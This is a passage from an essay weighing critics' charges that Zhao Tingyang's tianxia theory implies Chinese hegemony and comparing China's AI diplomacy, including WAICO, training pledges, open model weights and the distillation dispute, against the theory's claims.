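Dreyer makes inequality part of her definition, and in the sentence Zarrow quotes, she adds that "Confucian principles of benevolence" govern the unequal parties. Benevolence makes inequality easier to bear, but the weaker party is still subordinate and can do little if the benevolence stops. Hun Joon Kim, whom Chu quotes, doubts that the weaker parties in the old order submitted voluntarily. He thinks this looks like a myth from the periphery, and that China's structural power better explains their submission.

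Zhao's early work gives Dreyer some support. In *The Tianxia System*, a review of two of Zhao's books, Zhang (2010) reports that a central idea of the 2005 book was to remake the world along the lines of a family. Shangguan reads the same book as preferring a hierarchical "family-state system" to the equality of states. A Confucian family may be affectionate, but parents have an authority over their children that the children never acquire over them. A world modeled on such a family would have to give some country that kind of authority over the others.

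Some scholars sympathetic to tianxia also see it as hierarchical. In *Tianxia, or another Grossraum?* (2022), the Japanese legal scholar Tokujin Matsudaira argues that tianxia could suit democracies as well as authoritarian states, because Confucian texts, like written constitutions, are open to interpretation. But he calls the Confucian order between states "highly hierarchical". Under that order, small states should respect large ones, and large states should answer defiance with diplomatic pressure instead of troops. He concedes that an order presuming inequality is useful to authoritarian governments.

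Ge, a historian at Fudan University, thinks admirers of tianxia have replaced the real past with an imaginary one. In his view, the old order always separated inner from outer, Chinese from barbarian and high from low, and modern writers overlook this because China's rise has made them want China to have a universal mission. Ren Jiantao (2022), in *Tianxia*, agrees that the word's geographical, political and international meanings all once centered on China, though he thinks scholars can reinterpret them. Allen Chun, whom Zarrow quotes, adds that empires everywhere have ruled many peoples, so China's diversity is not evidence that it wasn't an empire.

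Some Chinese writers fit Ge's description well. Chu cites the economist Sheng Hong, who wrote that China had built up its economy and army partly "to fight for a chance to spread Tianxia-ism to the world". The philosopher Guo Yi expects humanity to become a single nation by assimilation, as he believes happened in China. The charge of hegemony plainly applies to views like these. Zhao holds neither view, since he wants states and cultures to survive.

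Zhang, then at Tsinghua University, calls the Sinocentric reading of Zhao a "fundamental misunderstanding", because Zhao wants to give an old concept a new meaning, not revive the old order. Zhang objects instead that Zhao has imagined a beautiful utopia with no way to reach it. Zhao expects states to copy the best available strategy, but Zhang argues that they may not recognize which one is best. Zhao also expects cooperation to bring larger gains than acting alone, but Zhang argues that the parties may disagree about their common interests and may be able to prove the gains only afterwards.

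Zhang connects his criticism to Callahan's, although the two seem to conflict, because a theory that nobody can put into practice is a poor plan for domination. He thinks one of the main reasons foreigners suspect an imperial revival is that Zhao does not explain how his world institution would be designed. If a theorist does not say who will set up a world order, readers will ask who would be strong enough to do it. Debray had the same worry when he used the phrase "Pax Sinica".

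### People who want to stay out

Callahan's remark about conversion raises the case of people who would rather not be included, whereas most arguments about inclusion concern excluded people, such as refugees or minorities.

In an order of separate states, a people that wants little to do with its neighbors has a recognized position as foreigners. Foreigners miss some benefits, but they have some protection because their neighbors have no authority to tell them how to live. Japan, for example, kept out nearly all Europeans from the 1630s to the 1850s. This protection was never complete, and American warships ended Japan's seclusion, but the United States could not claim that Japan had already been under its authority.

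If nobody is outside the order, no people can be foreign in this sense. A people that refuses to take part is then a member that either has not yet understood the order's benefits or is breaking its rules. Other members will want to teach it in the first case and punish it in the second. Callahan's objection therefore applies to any all-inclusive order, even a peaceful one that China does not lead.

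The historical version of tianxia had this difficulty. MCLC's *Xu Jilin, 'The New Tianxia'*, an introduction to Xu's essay, describes an open order that welcomed peoples from the periphery as long as they recognized its brilliance. That condition is a problem for anyone who does not share this view of the order. According to Zarrow, Koreans and Vietnamese had close contact with China but hardly thought of themselves as insiders, and they worked hard to keep their territory and culture separate.

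"No outside" can mean that nobody may be shut out, so members must admit anyone who wants to join, but everyone else is free to decline. It can also mean that nobody may stay out, which is a claim of authority over people who have not agreed to it.

Zhao's ethics requires only that every country be free to join the tianxia system, but his argument about dangerous technology requires that every country actually join, because a country that stayed out could still endanger everyone else.

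Zhao could narrow the claim so that a people may stay out of everything except the limits that prevent grave harm to others. It would keep its own government, religion and economy, but could not run a secret data center capable of training a dangerous system. This would still be coercion, but it would not require anyone to convert. Zhao would have to admit that peoples can remain outside his order for most purposes. He would also need a court or some other body to decide which refusals are dangerous, because a dominant state would be tempted to treat any resistance as dangerous.

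### An open throne

Zhao's main reply is that his system has no hierarchy and no single center. Zhang adds in his support that the theory opens the right to govern to all peoples. Zhang's point is a good answer to anyone who thinks Zhao has reserved the highest position for the Chinese, but it does not answer Dreyer, because the highest position still ranks above the others even if it is open to everyone. The Chinese throne was open in this sense, and Mongols and Manchus both won it.

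A network without a center can also acquire one. The engineers who designed the internet gave it no central controller, and a few large companies came to dominate it anyway. Zhao says a tianxia order would start without a center, but to keep it that way he would need rules that stop any member from gaining too much control, as in Deudney's proposal to divide the nuclear launch codes.

Chu adds that Zhao has repeatedly rejected accusations of Sinocentrism and authoritarianism without clearly rejecting those ideas themselves. Instead, he has played down or denied the ethnocentrism of ancient China. This is a reason for caution, though someone can have too rosy a view of the past without wanting to restore it. There is also some tension between Zhao's goal of an order in which no country is special and the special part he gives China in bringing it about. According to Zhang, Zhao writes because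 he wants to "rethink China" and believes it can become a new kind of great power that is responsible for the whole world.

Defenders can also argue that the possible misuse of a theory does not refute it. Zhao should welcome this argument, since he complains that the United States uses human rights to override other countries' sovereignty and advance its own interests. If he is right, that is an objection to American policy, and people still have a right not to be tortured. Likewise, Zhao's theory would not be false just because a Chinese government called its own dominance tianxia.

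The argument is sound, but it works better for some theories than for others. A government that tortures people in the name of human rights breaks the rules it appeals to, and its victims can point this out. Zhao's standards give the weak less to appeal to, because a dominant state could satisfy Confucian improvement with small gains for everyone and claim to have the people's hearts without consulting anyone. A hegemon could therefore follow Zhao's theory fully, which is a defect in the theory even if Zhao himself hates hegemony.

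Zhao's voting scheme is a better defense against Callahan's charge than any of Zhao's statements about his intentions, because billions of people could vote against the dominant state's proposals. But a state that controlled the choice of experts could still block what the voters wanted.

### Taking tianxia away from China

*Re-Worlding China*, a more recent defense published by E-International Relations, argues that admirers and critics have both "nationalized" tianxia by assuming that it belongs to China. Admirers treat it as China's gift to the world, while critics treat it as China's plan for the world. The essay instead defines tianxia as a system in which everyone is "bound to relate" to everyone else.

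On this account, people can relate in two ways. They may share a principle, such as a religion or a belief in human rights, and trust strangers who hold it too. If they have no common principle, they may improvise a relationship through rituals and gifts. Between states, a gift might be a favorable vote, a lower tariff or a generous number of work visas. Tianxia relies mainly on improvised relationships, so it does not require strangers to adopt anyone's beliefs.

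This improves on conversion. When a relationship breaks down, the Confucian advice is to examine one's own conduct first and to offer a concession. When refused, a powerful state that followed this advice would ask what it had done to cause the refusal.

The essay also shows how fragile this patience is with a story about Confucius. In it, Confucius, who taught self-examination, gains high office in the state of Lu and promptly has an eloquent rival named Mao executed for having a treacherous character. Scholars have long doubted that the execution happened, but the essay reasonably concludes that even saints blame others once they have power.

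Removing the national label also leaves the inequality in place. A rich country can give more than a poor one can return, so the poor one may become indebted to a country it did not choose as a friend. People who are bound to relate cannot refuse the relationship. Gifts would be a weak basis for limits on AI in any case. The essay suggests that a state may follow the World Health Organization's rules as a gift to other members, and withdraw that gift when another relationship matters more. A state that treated a limit on AI training this way could drop it when the temptation to race was greatest.

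### Xu, Na and Babones

Several scholars have proposed versions of tianxia that could answer the charge of hegemony. Such a version guarantees equality only if its weaker members can protect themselves without relying on the goodwill of the stronger ones, for instance through a vote, a veto or a right to leave.

According to Reading the China Dream, a website of translations, Xu Jilin and Ge were both responding to New Confucians and others who insist that Chinese civilization is unique. Ge attacks the New Confucians directly, while Xu tries to reclaim the tradition for liberal purposes. Xu calls for a "new Chinese universalism", which in Chu's account has no center or hierarchy. Different cultures would talk to one another until they found an "overlapping consensus", the values that all of them can accept. Xu calls any attempt to restore a Sinocentric order reactionary.

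Xu's proposal treats cultures as equals in one respect, since a value that any culture rejects cannot be part of the consensus. Beyond that, he mostly just promises equality. He describes no institution through which a small country could stop a large one from ignoring the consensus. Chu sees little practical difference between Xu's proposal and existing international bodies.

Chu also thinks Xu puts China back at the center in another way. Xu contrasts an open, tolerant Chinese civilization with a narrow, nationalist Western one, and his only example of a working tianxia is China. He believes the Chinese suffered a deep crisis of identity when the West made them give up their tradition. Chu asks why other peoples should then give up their own traditions for a Chinese one, and how Xu could answer a people that refused because it feared the same kind of crisis.

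The question is good, but Chu's conclusion is too strong. An idea from China need not put China in charge, just as countries that adopted English-style parliaments did not put themselves under Westminster's rule. Chu has found a bias in Xu's argument for his order, which is less serious than a bias in the order itself.

Na Jong-seok, a professor at Yonsei University in Seoul, starts from the Great Unity, the ancient ideal that Chinese officials also quote. In *Confucian Theory of Justice and Criticisms of Meritocracy*, Na (2024) interprets the line that all under heaven belongs to everyone as meaning that no person or group may monopolize or inherit power, and that the people should choose the virtuous and able for office. He argues that Mencius identified the will of Heaven with the consent of ordinary people, who may resist as a last resort when a privileged few monopolize power and make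 life hard for everyone else. Na sees this ideal at work in Korea from the peasant uprising of 1894 to the constitution of 1948.

Na and Zhao both rely on Jizi's ancient scheme of five votes. The original text calls it "great unity" when all five agree. Na emphasizes that the scheme requires the people's agreement, while Zhao derives from it expert committees that can overrule the people. The text partly supports both, since the people have a vote, but only one of five. Na objects to government by a virtuous elite because, if the leaders really had superior knowledge, it would be hard to explain why they should listen to the people (quoted in Jung 2024, *Confucian Political Thought, Its Possibility as a Critical Theory*). The same objection applies to Zhao's committees.

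Na's version is the most egalitarian of these, because it includes consent, open offices and a right of resistance. But he designed it for the citizens of one country, and a small nation cannot vote out a large one the way Koreans can vote out their own government. *Tianxia World Order and Daedong Democracy* (2025), a conference paper, combines Na's and Zhao's ideas to support a democratic and ecological world order (*daedong* is Korean for Great Unity). If such an order extended the right of resistance to nations, they would have the right to refuse that Zhao's theory lacks.

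Jung doubts, however, that Confucianism has enough room for people who are truly different. He thinks Mencius's confidence in the goodness of human nature may not account for unavoidable conflicts. If everyone is good at heart, a stubborn refusal looks like an error to correct, which leads back to conversion.

Salvatore Babones, a sociologist at the University of Sydney, argues in *American Tianxia* (2017) that the world already has a tianxia and that it is American. In his account, people and companies everywhere find it worthwhile to work within networks of money, education and trade centered on the United States, much as Ming China's neighbors found it worthwhile to deal with the imperial court. Babones has also praised Zhao's *All under Heaven* for imagining a world society "in which no one is excluded, everyone is respected", but his own version neither includes nor promises equality.

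If Babones is right, tianxia is not especially Chinese, and those who fear a tianxia hegemon already live under one, the United States. He would also have confirmed most of Dreyer's definition, since an order centered on America is still a relationship among unequals. Countries can stay out of it, as Cuba has largely done, but they lose a lot by doing so.

### Judging a theory and judging a government

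A critic can show from Zhao's books alone that the theory cannot both bind everyone and admit only those who volunteer. The books also show that comparing the world to a Confucian family implies a ranking, and that no rule prevents the strongest member from founding the order on its own terms. These objections hold even if Zhao is sincere.

Some critics too quickly equate Zhao's theory with the Chinese government's aims. An essay from the China Research Center argues that the Communist Party has revived the centralized empire of the Qin and Han dynasties, accepts the order of sovereign states only selectively, and "predictably seeks a new tianxia world order". But in Zhao's account, the Qin empire destroyed tianxia, so the essay uses the word to mean nearly the opposite of what he does. Even if the essay is right about the Party, it does not count against his theory.

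Callahan's *China's grand strategy in a post-western world* is more careful, treating the visions of Chinese intellectuals as rivals to Beijing's official talk of a "harmonious world". He predicted that tianxia would matter mainly inside China, but this is a claim about the theory's effects, so reading Zhao cannot confirm it.

Dykmann and Bruun (2021) offer some support for the charge in *China's Pledge to Civilise "All Under Heaven"*. They argue that a Chinese-led order built on ancient concepts and claims of exceptional virtue would amount to an empire, but that China lacks the cultural appeal to create one. They think the talk of civilizing the world mostly serves to rally the Chinese public and help the party-state survive. But they rely mainly on works in English, and acknowledge that some Chinese authors may have been writing for foreigners. A study of what Chinese readers take from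 tianxia, and whether it makes them more or less nationalist, would be better evidence.

The Chinese government has promised never to seek hegemony, and this promise needs the same care as the philosophical ones. *Hegemony in Chinese* examines the Chinese word *ba*, which implies immorality as well as leadership. A government that thought its leadership was moral could therefore lead all the others and believe it had kept its promise. How it treats a weaker country that rejects one of its proposals is better evidence than the promise.

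## How China's AI diplomacy compares with tianxia's claims

Critics of China's AI diplomacy say its inclusive language hides an interest in selling Chinese technology and spreading Chinese standards. China clearly has that interest, but Zhao's theory does not require China to be unselfish. If a warning system saves lives abroad and wins customers for Chinese companies, it qualifies as Confucian improvement. The criticism is more serious when a deal leaves other countries worse off, when someone is excluded, or when China escapes rules that bind others.

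### An organization in Shanghai

China's largest project of this kind is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which it proposed on 26 July 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization based in Shanghai that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system. This is a little awkward for China, which calls the UN the main channel for governing AI, though it says WAICO will support the UN's work.

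According to a July report from Xinhua, the state news agency, WAICO is meant to help developing countries build their ability to use AI through training, joint research and technical cooperation. It is also meant to match countries that have technology with countries that need it, and to support the UN and its development goals. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an outside summary, also lists promoting safe and ethical AI among its objectives.

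Xinhua calls WAICO a platform for exchange and adds that it will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any member's AI development. That wording leaves room for necessary constraints, but Xinhua does not name any. WAICO is therefore very different from the upper level that Zhao wants:

| | WAICO | Zhao's upper level |
|---|---|---|
| Members | States that choose to sign | Every people |
| Basis | Sovereign equality | A world constitution |
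| Main work | Training, access to technology, industrial cooperation | Controlling dangers that no state can control alone |
| Power over members | No stated power to limit their AI | Binding decisions on global problems |

According to Xinhua, the agreement includes decision procedures, but neither Xinhua nor the ministry describes them or explains who will pay for the organization. Voting and funding largely determine how equal the members of such a body are. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded a decade earlier, votes depend mainly on capital. China has about 26 percent of the votes and major decisions need 75 percent, so China alone can block them. The United States has the same kind of veto at the International Monetary Fund, where it holds about 16.5 percent of the votes and the most important decisions need 85 percent. Even if WAICO's members had equal votes,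 a host that paid most of the budget would have a great deal of influence over the organization's work.

China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026), making China the first member to do so. Nine days later, a commentary in the *Guangming Daily*, a Communist Party newspaper, cited this speed as proof that China had not created WAICO for show. But the commentary also said that China's planning agency was still working to get the organization into operation. At the end of 2026, WAICO has a treaty and a headquarters city but no decisions by which to judge it.

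### Who has joined

*World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists the first signers besides China as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African states and twelve Asian ones. The state broadcaster CCTV reported eight more signatures at the end of July, from Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica. By 9 November the organization had 38 founding members, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman told Xinhua that China hoped more countries would join.

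The first 37 signers included countries that are not opponents of the United States. Brazil and Indonesia have close ties with both the United States and China, and Vietnam fought a war with China in 1979. But neither the United States nor any member of the European Union was among the 37.

WAICO is open to every country, which satisfies "no outside" if the principle only forbids excluding anyone. But Zhao's argument about dangerous technology requires every country to join. China is the only current member with companies close to the AI frontier, so a WAICO limit on AI training would not apply to their American competitors.

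Membership is also open only to states. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips, but Beijing considers the island part of China and opposes its membership in organizations of states. Taiwan will almost certainly be excluded, whatever its people want. Zhao's principle concerns peoples as well as governments, so excluding Taiwan is an exception to it that follows directly from Beijing's official doctrine of sovereignty.

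### Training, regional centers and weather warnings

Xi announced three measures the day after the signing. Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026) reports that China will offer developing countries 5,000 places in AI courses and seminars over five years. According to Li Qun, a commentator for a Chinese news site, China will also build centers for applying AI with six regional groups, including the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and help 30 countries adopt Mazu, an AI weather-warning system.

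The training began quickly. *Legal Daily* reports that the Foreign Ministry presented a seminar at Peking University, from 7 to 12 September, as the first step in carrying out the pledge. The business news service Yicai reports that representatives of more than 30 countries attended and that the seminar was the fourth in its series. China was therefore already running such courses, and some of the 5,000 places may replace training it would have offered anyway.

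The pledge is also modest. Its 5,000 places over five years come to an average of about 37 for each of the 134 countries in the main bloc of developing states at the UN. If each seminar had 60 participants, China would need to hold about 17 a year. It could easily afford this, but a week-long seminar in Beijing will not give an official the training of an engineer.

In October China published a progress report on a capacity-building plan it had announced in 2024. People's Daily Online (2026) describes cases from several fields but gives no totals for people trained or money spent. Mazu, one of the cases, should be fairly easy to evaluate, because people can check whether a national weather service issues warnings with it and compare those warnings with the actual storms.

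Another case is FlagOS, free software for running AI on different makes of chip. It lets a university in a poor country use whatever chips it can afford. It also helps Chinese chipmakers, because much AI software works best on chips from the American company Nvidia, and FlagOS makes it easier to switch. Leaving aside Nvidia, which could lose customers, this is about as clear a Confucian improvement as these programs offer.

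Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, said when he opened the September seminar that capacity building should not be one-sided giving and should help countries acquire the underlying ability to develop on their own. That is a useful standard, and the best sign of meeting it would be that former trainees can replace a Chinese product with an Indian or American one when it suits them. Li Qun, who strongly approves of the program, expects it to be less neutral and writes that it will pass on China's whole experience of building and governing an AI industry. Officials who learn regulation from Chinese examples may well write rules that Chinese companies find easy to follow.

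None of these measures puts anyone above the state. China decides how many places to offer and could stop offering them, and recipients have no legal claim to any.

### Open weights as a gift and as a route to influence

Chinese companies have probably done more for inclusion than these official programs have, by publishing their models' weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and adapt it. The leading American companies mostly sell access to models they keep on their own machines, and they can cut a customer off.

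Published weights are close to what economists call a public good. One person's copy does not leave less for others, and the company cannot take it back. The *People's Daily* makes this argument with a comparison it says is popular in technology circles. In this comparison, some people in the West treat data as the new oil, to possess and extract, while China treats it as water, which is valuable because it flows. CCTV, in a July report on the Shanghai conference, says people have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times, more than any other country's. The figure counts downloads rather than users, and one company's servers may download the same model many times.

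Chinese officials and American politicians both cite Airbnb's use of Chinese AI but draw opposite conclusions from it. Xinhua presents it as evidence of shared benefit, reporting that the American company's customer service system uses Alibaba's open Qwen model and has cut the time needed to resolve a problem from nearly three hours to six seconds. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026) summarizes a report that also uses Airbnb as an example, published on 20 November by the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives. The chairmen call the spread of Chinese models a security risk and warn that removing them later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

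Both accounts can be true, since a company can save money with a tool and come to depend on it. Airbnb depends on Qwen less than it would on a closed model, because it could keep running its copy if Alibaba stopped publishing new ones. It would still miss the improvements and have to rebuild whatever it had designed around Qwen. The chairmen's security concern is also reasonable, because nobody can yet rule out hidden behavior by inspecting a model's billions of numbers. But the same is true of American models, so a government in Nairobi or Jakarta has as much reason to worry about those.

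Open models can spread influence without any hidden behavior. Chinese chatbots have to avoid certain political subjects, and a school abroad that adopts a Chinese model may get some of the same evasions. Tang Shiqi raised this problem when he warned the AI powers against exporting their own values with their models. Users can retrain an open model, unlike a closed one, to remove these evasions, but many will use it unchanged.

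Read strictly, Zhao's Confucian improvement requires that everyone gain, so it would rule out free Chinese models, which take customers from American companies. It would also rule out nearly every cheaper product, which is a strange result. The test works much better for treaties between governments than for markets.

China's promotion of open models conflicts more deeply with Zhao's ideas about control. A world authority could withdraw a license to train a model, but nobody can withdraw weights that thousands of people have copied. Today's open models may be safe enough for this not to matter, but publishing every model would eventually mean releasing an unsafe one. Openness would then give everyone the benefits while making it impossible to protect them from the danger. Chinese officials promote open models and also call for controllable AI, and at some level of capability they will have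 to choose between the two.

### The dispute over distillation

Some American officials think that part of what China is giving away is American work. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, September 2026, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions.

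Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing products. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique in talks in July (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, Reuters, November 2026). One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have nearly caught up. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither view comes from a neutral party. The answer matters for policy because, if the American official is right, the gap should widen again once American companies learn to block distillation.

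China defends the technique as normal but does not address whether the Chinese companies broke the terms they had accepted. Zhao's own Golden Rule sets a stricter standard than common practice or those terms, since it forbids doing to others what they would not like. The American companies object to the technique in their terms of use. But they trained their own models on books and web pages without the authors' agreement, and many of those authors sued. Under Zhao's rule both sides are at fault, and the American companies deserve less sympathy than their complaints suggest.

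Distillation is the kind of copying that Zhao's imitation test predicts, but so far it has led to accusations and tighter security rather than making competition pointless. A country that fears losing its lead has good reason to hide its work, and the more two countries hide from each other, the harder it will be for them to verify an agreement.

A tianxia court would have jurisdiction over such a dispute. In reality, one government's security agencies made the accusation, the other government rejected it, and neither government has asked an outside body to decide. WAICO could not decide it because one party is not a member.

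### What the United States offers

The American government also wants other countries to rely on its technology, and says so more openly. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, calls for exporting the full range of American AI technology, from chips to standards, to all countries "willing to join America's AI alliance", and warns that they would otherwise turn to America's rivals. It also encourages American companies to publish open models, partly for their "geostrategic value". The House chairmen's recommendation follows the same reasoning, that the spread of open models is useful to a country when the models are its own and dangerous when they are a rival's.

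The American alliance-based approach fails tianxia's test of "no outside" more plainly than China's does, because an alliance has outsiders by definition. Washington deliberately excludes China by restricting chip sales to it. American officials can reply that an honest alliance is better than a universal order that one country dominates, and that they have no duty to arm a competitor. President Trump has also rejected any international scheme to govern AI, which shows that his government will accept no authority above itself.

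American self-interest has often produced public goods. The United States lets civilians everywhere use GPS for free, which has helped farmers and rescue workers in countries that didn't pay for it. GPS has also helped American companies and encouraged much of the world to build its devices around an American system. China responded by building its own system, BeiDou. Mazu may similarly help the countries that adopt it, improve China's reputation, and give a rival a reason to build an alternative.

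Powell, who sees China's approach as a "Digital Westphalia", treats the two powers less evenly. He calls the American approach "techno-colonialism", in which a few companies collect fees from countries that cannot do without their products, and calls China a "great enabling power". He is right that a country renting a closed American model can lose it through sanctions or a change of policy. He also argues that cheap electricity, at about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in some Chinese industrial regions compared with 12 in the United States, gives China a lasting cost advantage. But a supplier can charge low prices and still act in its own interest. Countries that build their computing centers around Huawei's chips will depend on Huawei for repairs and replacements, even if the models that run on them are free.

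### Why governments accept the offer

At the opening of the Shanghai conference, Kazakh president Kassym-Jomart Tokayev said that WAICO could become a leading institution in shaping the future of AI. UN secretary-general António Guterres also attended, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table" and reports his view that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern the technology.

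Hasan Muhammad (2026), in *WAICO 2026 Signals a Shift in Global Tech Governance*, writes from Karachi that one-sided governance is giving way to something more representative. Jean Bosco Musabe, a dean at a private university in Kigali, told Xinhua that China's open models and training were making the world's AI more balanced. An Omani official interviewed by CCTV also praised China's open models, but said that cooperation between countries matters more than which of them is best.

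Chinese state media chose and published nearly all these comments, so we cannot tell from them how common such views are. Signatures are better evidence of support, because signing a treaty takes more effort than making a favorable comment. By that measure, support is real but limited. More than 140 countries co-sponsored China's 2024 UN resolution on AI capacity building, according to the *Guangming Daily*, and the United States also supported it. WAICO has 38 founding members, fewer than a third of the number in the developing countries' bloc. However, new organizations often grow slowly, and many governments may be waiting to see the budget.

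The governments that signed had sensible reasons to do so without believing in tianxia or in China's goodwill. Most of them have no frontier AI laboratory and little say in the rules that American, Chinese and European authorities write. Membership gives them a voice and perhaps cheaper technology, and Xinhua says they remain free to work with anyone else. A government that distrusts both China and the United States can accept training from one and buy chips from the other, which Yan would call hedging.

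Critics can answer that the disadvantages come later. WAICO may give its members equal votes while China supplies the headquarters, the teachers and most of the technology, and Caixin Global sees it as a sign of Beijing's ambition to lead in standards and infrastructure. A small country would then have a vote in an organization whose terms another country had set. This is the inequality that worries Dreyer, and it could arise without any threat or bad intention. But a finance minister in Togo has to compare WAICO with the available alternatives, and an unequal arrangement that Togo can leave may still be the best of them.

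### Interests, principles and an older railway

China's conduct so far is partly consistent with tianxia. Its programs offer gains to most participants, and it invites more countries than the United States does. But China has not proposed any authority that could overrule states, including itself, and Zhao thinks AI requires this part of the theory.

Even if China's AI diplomacy were consistent with tianxia, that would not show that tianxia caused it. Between 1970 and 1975 China, though very poor, built a railway of some 1,860 kilometers between Tanzania and Zambia, financed it with an interest-free loan, and sent tens of thousands of workers. It wanted African friends in its rivalry with Moscow and Washington. During the last years of construction, the Communist Party was running a national campaign against Confucius. If Chinese leaders could be this generous to Africa while denouncing the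 Confucian tradition, that tradition is not needed to explain their successors' offer of 5,000 training places.

Stronger evidence would have to come from a case where the principle conflicts with China's interests. For example, China could let WAICO's members inspect its largest data centers, or accept a limit on training that they had approved over its objections, while American companies continued without one. Commercial advantage would be a very poor explanation for either decision, but fear of the technology would still be a good one. Only records of how Chinese leaders reached the decision could show whether tianxia influenced it.
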